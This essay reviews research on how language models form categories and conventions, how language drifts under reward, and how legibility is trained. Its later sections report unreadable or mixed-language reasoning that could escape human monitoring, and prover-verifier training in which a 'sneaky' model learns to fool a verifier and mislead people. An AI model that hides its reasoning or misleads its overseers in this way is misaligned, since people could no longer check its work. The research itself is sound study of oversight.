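Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with three psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. They sorted the words into clusters using each model's representations, then compared the clusters with the human categories. On adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 for words without context and about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an early model that learned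 to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse at capturing which members of a category people consider typical. Shani and colleagues measured whether a model represented "robin" as closer to "bird" than it did "penguin", and correlated this closeness with people's ratings of how typical each member is. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind today's chatbots.

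Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found the same weak match with human typicality ratings and tried to improve on it with sparse autoencoders. Counting the active features that two words shared worked no better, and for most categories the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Many of the features for "shovel" also failed to stay active when the phrase became "yellow shovel", even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. This may be a fault of the autoencoders rather than of the model's concepts. The main results on typicality also come from a very small model.

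Results for moral categories are similar. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) found that all 23 models it examined represented sanctity and degradation as opposites, but four did not represent fairness and cheating that way. Even at the best layer, the correlation between an action's closeness to the centre of its category and people's typicality ratings averaged only 0.37.

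### What models do with their categories

The distance between a network's representations of two words is an indirect measure of a concept. A model might represent "robin" and "penguin" as equally close to "bird" and still treat robins as the more typical birds when it answers a question.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models simple requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency doesn't explain this. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in text, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses, but it averaged 63%. The models' behaviour therefore shows that they strongly favour one first example of a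 category. They may still not share people's sense of the other members, because they rarely gave the answers that people tend to give second, such as "tomato".

Emotions also seem to have sharper boundaries for models than for people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and models judged emotional situations on many dimensions, and a simple classifier then predicted the emotion from those judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.26 with people's judgements and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Freyd argued that continuous feelings become discrete categories when people put them into words. This could explain the difference, since a language model has only the words. But part of it may have a simpler cause. People feel differently about the same situation, so judgements pooled from many people overlap more between emotions than judgements from a single model.

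In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a closer match with people by prompting a model for concepts in context. They gave Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, a few descriptions paired with words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded its internal activity just before it produced the word. They could use these representations to assign objects to human categories with 91% accuracy and to predict how people rate things on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 scales, with a median of 0.82.

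Some of this success may come from the descriptions, because a definition often names the category. The model also did less well at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 68% for any predictor, because people disagree with each other. It failed most often when people had relied on colour or texture, which writers seldom describe.

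These studies suggest that text alone gives a model most of the boundaries of everyday human categories and a good deal of what people know about their members. The low typicality scores depend heavily on how researchers question the model. The gaps in colour and texture are more convincing evidence of a real difference between models and people, because there is an obvious reason text would not fill them.

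### Do people compress less?

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X;C) + β × average of ‖e − ē‖²

The first term is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. In the second, *e* is the item's position in the model's representation and ē is the centre of its category, so the term measures how spread out the items in each category are. The researchers set β to 1. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

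However, the comparison favours the models. Their clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that looks for the groups with the least spread, which is what the second term measures. The human categories were scored on the same map, though people did not use it to make them. If a model represents penguins as close to seals, k-means can improve its score by grouping the two together, while a human category that puts penguins with other birds scores worse. Two systems with the same number of equally large categories have identical first terms, so the k-means clusters are then very unlikely to score worse than the human categories.

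Zaslavsky and colleagues, by contrast, measured similarity with a model of human vision and found that human colour vocabularies are close to the limit of efficiency. Human categories might look efficient again if researchers scored them using people's similarity judgments. Shani's result shows that human categories are not the tightest groups in a language model's representation, but it does not show that people keep more detail than models do.

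Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their efficiency score and how well models do on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, did find a link between compression and performance, but they measured something else. Their score is

I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

where Z is the model's internal activity, X is the text it has read and Y is the text that follows. A score near 1 means that the model has kept little about what it read except what helps it to predict what comes next. Models with scores nearer to 1 did better on six benchmarks. Across 47 models, performance also correlated at 0.76 with how much a model's activity revealed about which answers people prefer. If training keeps what predicts human writing, it should keep the distinctions that writers mark in words and drop many that they leave out, which fits the trouble with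 colour and texture.

### Models that have to agree with one another

Learning from human text is different from taking part in a group that makes its own conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game to test how such a group behaves. Twenty-four copies of one language model played in random pairs. Each player chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. A player's prompt listed its last five rounds but never mentioned a wider group.

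All four models tested reached a group-wide convention, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached one. The convention arose from pairs of players adjusting to each other, since no player was trying to bring the whole group into agreement.

When the players could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on the letter A, because individual players overwhelmingly chose it from the start. Groups could also come to favour a letter that their members did not favour at first. Given only Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in its first round, which is not significantly different from half, but 56% of the time by the third. The model shifted towards M because of how it reacted to failure. A player that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many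 games, this asymmetry made M the usual winner.

Ashery and colleagues then added players that always used the rival letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. For the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group started with.

A convention of this kind involves no concept, since the letter Q does not sort anything into groups. Language models can also agree without a conversation. In Parikh's census, two answers drawn at random from the pool would both be "oak" about 90% of the time, although the models had never played a game with each other. In their work on colour terms, Imel and Zaslavsky let models develop categories as well as labels, but the models learned from earlier answers and had no partner to satisfy.

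Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer showed in 1964 that people shorten their descriptions when they keep talking about the same things. In 2024 Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested whether models that can process images do the same in repeated referential games. The models could often follow a partner's shortened descriptions, but they did not shorten their own unless the researchers gave them detailed instructions to do so. This is unsurprising if nothing discourages long messages. The speaker networks in Chaabouni's experiment also sent very long messages until the researchers penalised length.

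Human text contains many established conventions, but predicting it does not seem to give a model the habit of forming new ones with a partner. Further training can supply that habit. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), models were trained on conversations from television scripts in which people refer to the same thing again in fewer words. The models then formed better conventions in a referential game they had never practised. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models played simulated games with each other, without human examples. They learned to form conventions when their training combined a reward for success with a penalty for longer messages.

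### How a reward can pull words away from their meanings

When two models learn together from a shared reward, they may stop using words as people do. Researchers call this language drift. In an early case from 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook built agents that bargained over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate several thousand human negotiations, then practised against each other for points. When both agents kept learning, their English deteriorated, and newspapers later printed messages in which an agent repeated "to me" over and over. To prevent this, the researchers let only one agent learn from the reward, so that it had to keep making sense to a partner that still used words as the human negotiators had.

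The reward in such a game depends on the deal, and words affect it only by influencing the partner. If both players change together, a word can take on a new meaning without lowering either player's score. Word meanings drifted in the same way in Zhang's colour networks, where "purple" came to name a shade of sage.

In 2019 Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela measured drift with a translation game. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both first learned from human translations and were then rewarded only for the German. The German improved while the English got much worse. The researchers then added a reward for English to which a language model assigned high probability. This kept the English fluent, but fluent English can still mistranslate the French. The results were best when the English also had to fit a picture of the scene.

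In 2020 Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman distinguished drift in grammar, drift in literal meaning, and a third, subtler kind. Suppose a speaker has to describe a photograph of a man with a dog so that a listener can tell it from one of a man alone, and says "a man outdoors". The description is grammatical and true, but it would not help a person choose. A listener that has trained with this speaker may still have learned that the speaker says "outdoors" only when there is a dog. Checking each message for grammar and truth would not reveal this kind of drift.

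### DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning in two languages

Drift also occurs when a model writes only for itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its rewards depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required place, but not on the content of the reasoning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read and often mixed languages such as English and Chinese.

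For its next model, R1, DeepSeek started from examples of readable reasoning and added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language, such as English for an English question. DeepSeek reported that the reward made the model perform slightly worse, but kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

This loss suggests that mixing languages helps the model. In support of this, Yihao Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that forcing a bilingual model to reason in one language lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. But a model that has practised reasoning in two languages will probably do worse when it suddenly has to use one, even if a model that had always used one would have done just as well. DeepSeek's comparison avoids this problem because the reward was present throughout training, and it showed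 only a small loss.

The reward is also a crude measure of whether a person could understand the text, because it gives a full score to a page of muddled English but not to a clear sentence with one well-chosen Chinese term.

### New wording or new concepts?

A model that mixes languages may still be using human concepts. If R1-Zero switched to the Chinese word for "triangle" halfway through a proof, the proof would still be about triangles, and a bilingual reader could follow it.

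A change in meaning is harder to notice when the words remain ordinary English. In an example like Lazaridou's, the speaker and listener still use the word "outdoors", but for a different set of photographs. This doesn't necessarily mean that either network has lost the concept of being outdoors. They may only have attached the word to another concept that people also have, that of a dog.

Researchers need to test how a model sorts cases as well as how it writes. They could run Xu's test on a model before and after training that rewards only correct answers. If the model's writing became unreadable but it still grouped objects and rated animals as before, only the wording would have drifted. If the groupings changed too, and a person who had learned the model's vocabulary still could not predict how it would sort new cases, that would be evidence of a new concept.

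Studies of readability cannot settle whether models keep human concepts, because an unreadable passage could contain familiar steps in a private shorthand or steps for which people have no concept. Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that reward training often made their reasoning unreadable, though their final answers remained clear. When he made a model answer from only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the model had made some use of the unreadable parts. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be right.

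### Training a model to satisfy a weaker reader

One remedy is to reward a model for being understood. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They first found that when a model was trained only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions.

The researchers then trained a strong model against a much weaker verifier that judged whether solutions were correct. In some rounds, the strong model played a helpful role and received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In others, it played a sneaky role and received the highest reward for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solutions, and the cycle repeated. Without the sneaky role, the verifier might have learned to trust any solution that looked tidy.

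Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no person took part in the training. A weak network stood in for them, much as Rita's networks developed better codes when their listeners were still learning. But people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the training also taught the model to mislead.

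Here too, the helpful model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". In 2026 Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed reducing this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem without regard to readers, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a weak verifier can check it.

This division illustrates the difference between wording and concepts. The first model is under no pressure to use human concepts, so the approach works only if the second can express the first's solution in them. For school mathematics it probably can. Kirchner's method also needs problems with known answers, because training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct.

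### New words for what a model has learned

If a model has a concept for which people have no word, describing it in existing words may not be enough. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people and models need new words for each other's concepts. A new word would be more useful than a long description, because people could reuse it and combine it with other words.

The method adds one new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents that word, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. The training uses examples of answers that fit the concept and answers that don't. One such word let researchers control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

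Later that year Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord prompted models to explain the new words. They tested each explanation by giving it to the model in place of the word and checking whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Some explanations that made little sense to people still worked. For a word that produced very short answers, one model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter. The model's concept of a short answer matched the researchers', but the model connected it with a word that an English speaker would not normally choose.

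In these experiments, people chose the concept and the model learned a word for it. Teaching people a concept that started in a machine is harder. In the best example so far, four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas through chess positions, without any new words. One difficulty, as with Vafidis's networks, is that the representation does not determine which directions to name, so someone has to decide which of the many possible groupings should get a word.

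### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

Most mismatches between people and models involve familiar words. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client wants bold shapes and less text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the request. If the client replies that the result is "too childish", the system still can't determine whether to change the colours, the lettering or the pictures.

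They describe each side's understanding as a "frame". It contains the attributes that matter for the task, such as colour and amount of text, and the preferred value of each. It also includes how the attributes depend on one another, along with constraints, goals and priorities. Two frames are misaligned if they differ in any of these ways, but the difference needs repair only if it affects the task.

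The client can intervene in three ways. She can add facts, for example that children will see the poster from across a hallway. She can suggest thinking of it as a display in a children's museum rather than a birthday invitation. Or she can correct the frame directly by saying that being easy to read matters more than being original. The system responds, each side revises its frame, and they continue until the remaining differences no longer matter for the poster.

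This proposal draws on psychological theory, existing software and worked examples, so it is not yet evidence that such exchanges repair concepts better than ordinary prompting. Unlike the rewards for legibility, it lets a conversation partner point out which idea they understood differently. Kirchner's verifier can reject a solution but can't identify the source of a misunderstanding. Such feedback may be part of why partners helped people learn categories in Voiklis and Corter's experiment.

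Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the frame a system displays matches what happens inside the network. A system could list "simple shapes" as its priority and still rely on something else when it draws, so the client has to check the next poster as well as the list. A conversation doesn't normally change a model's weights, so a meaning one client works out with the model may not carry over to the next client's conversation.
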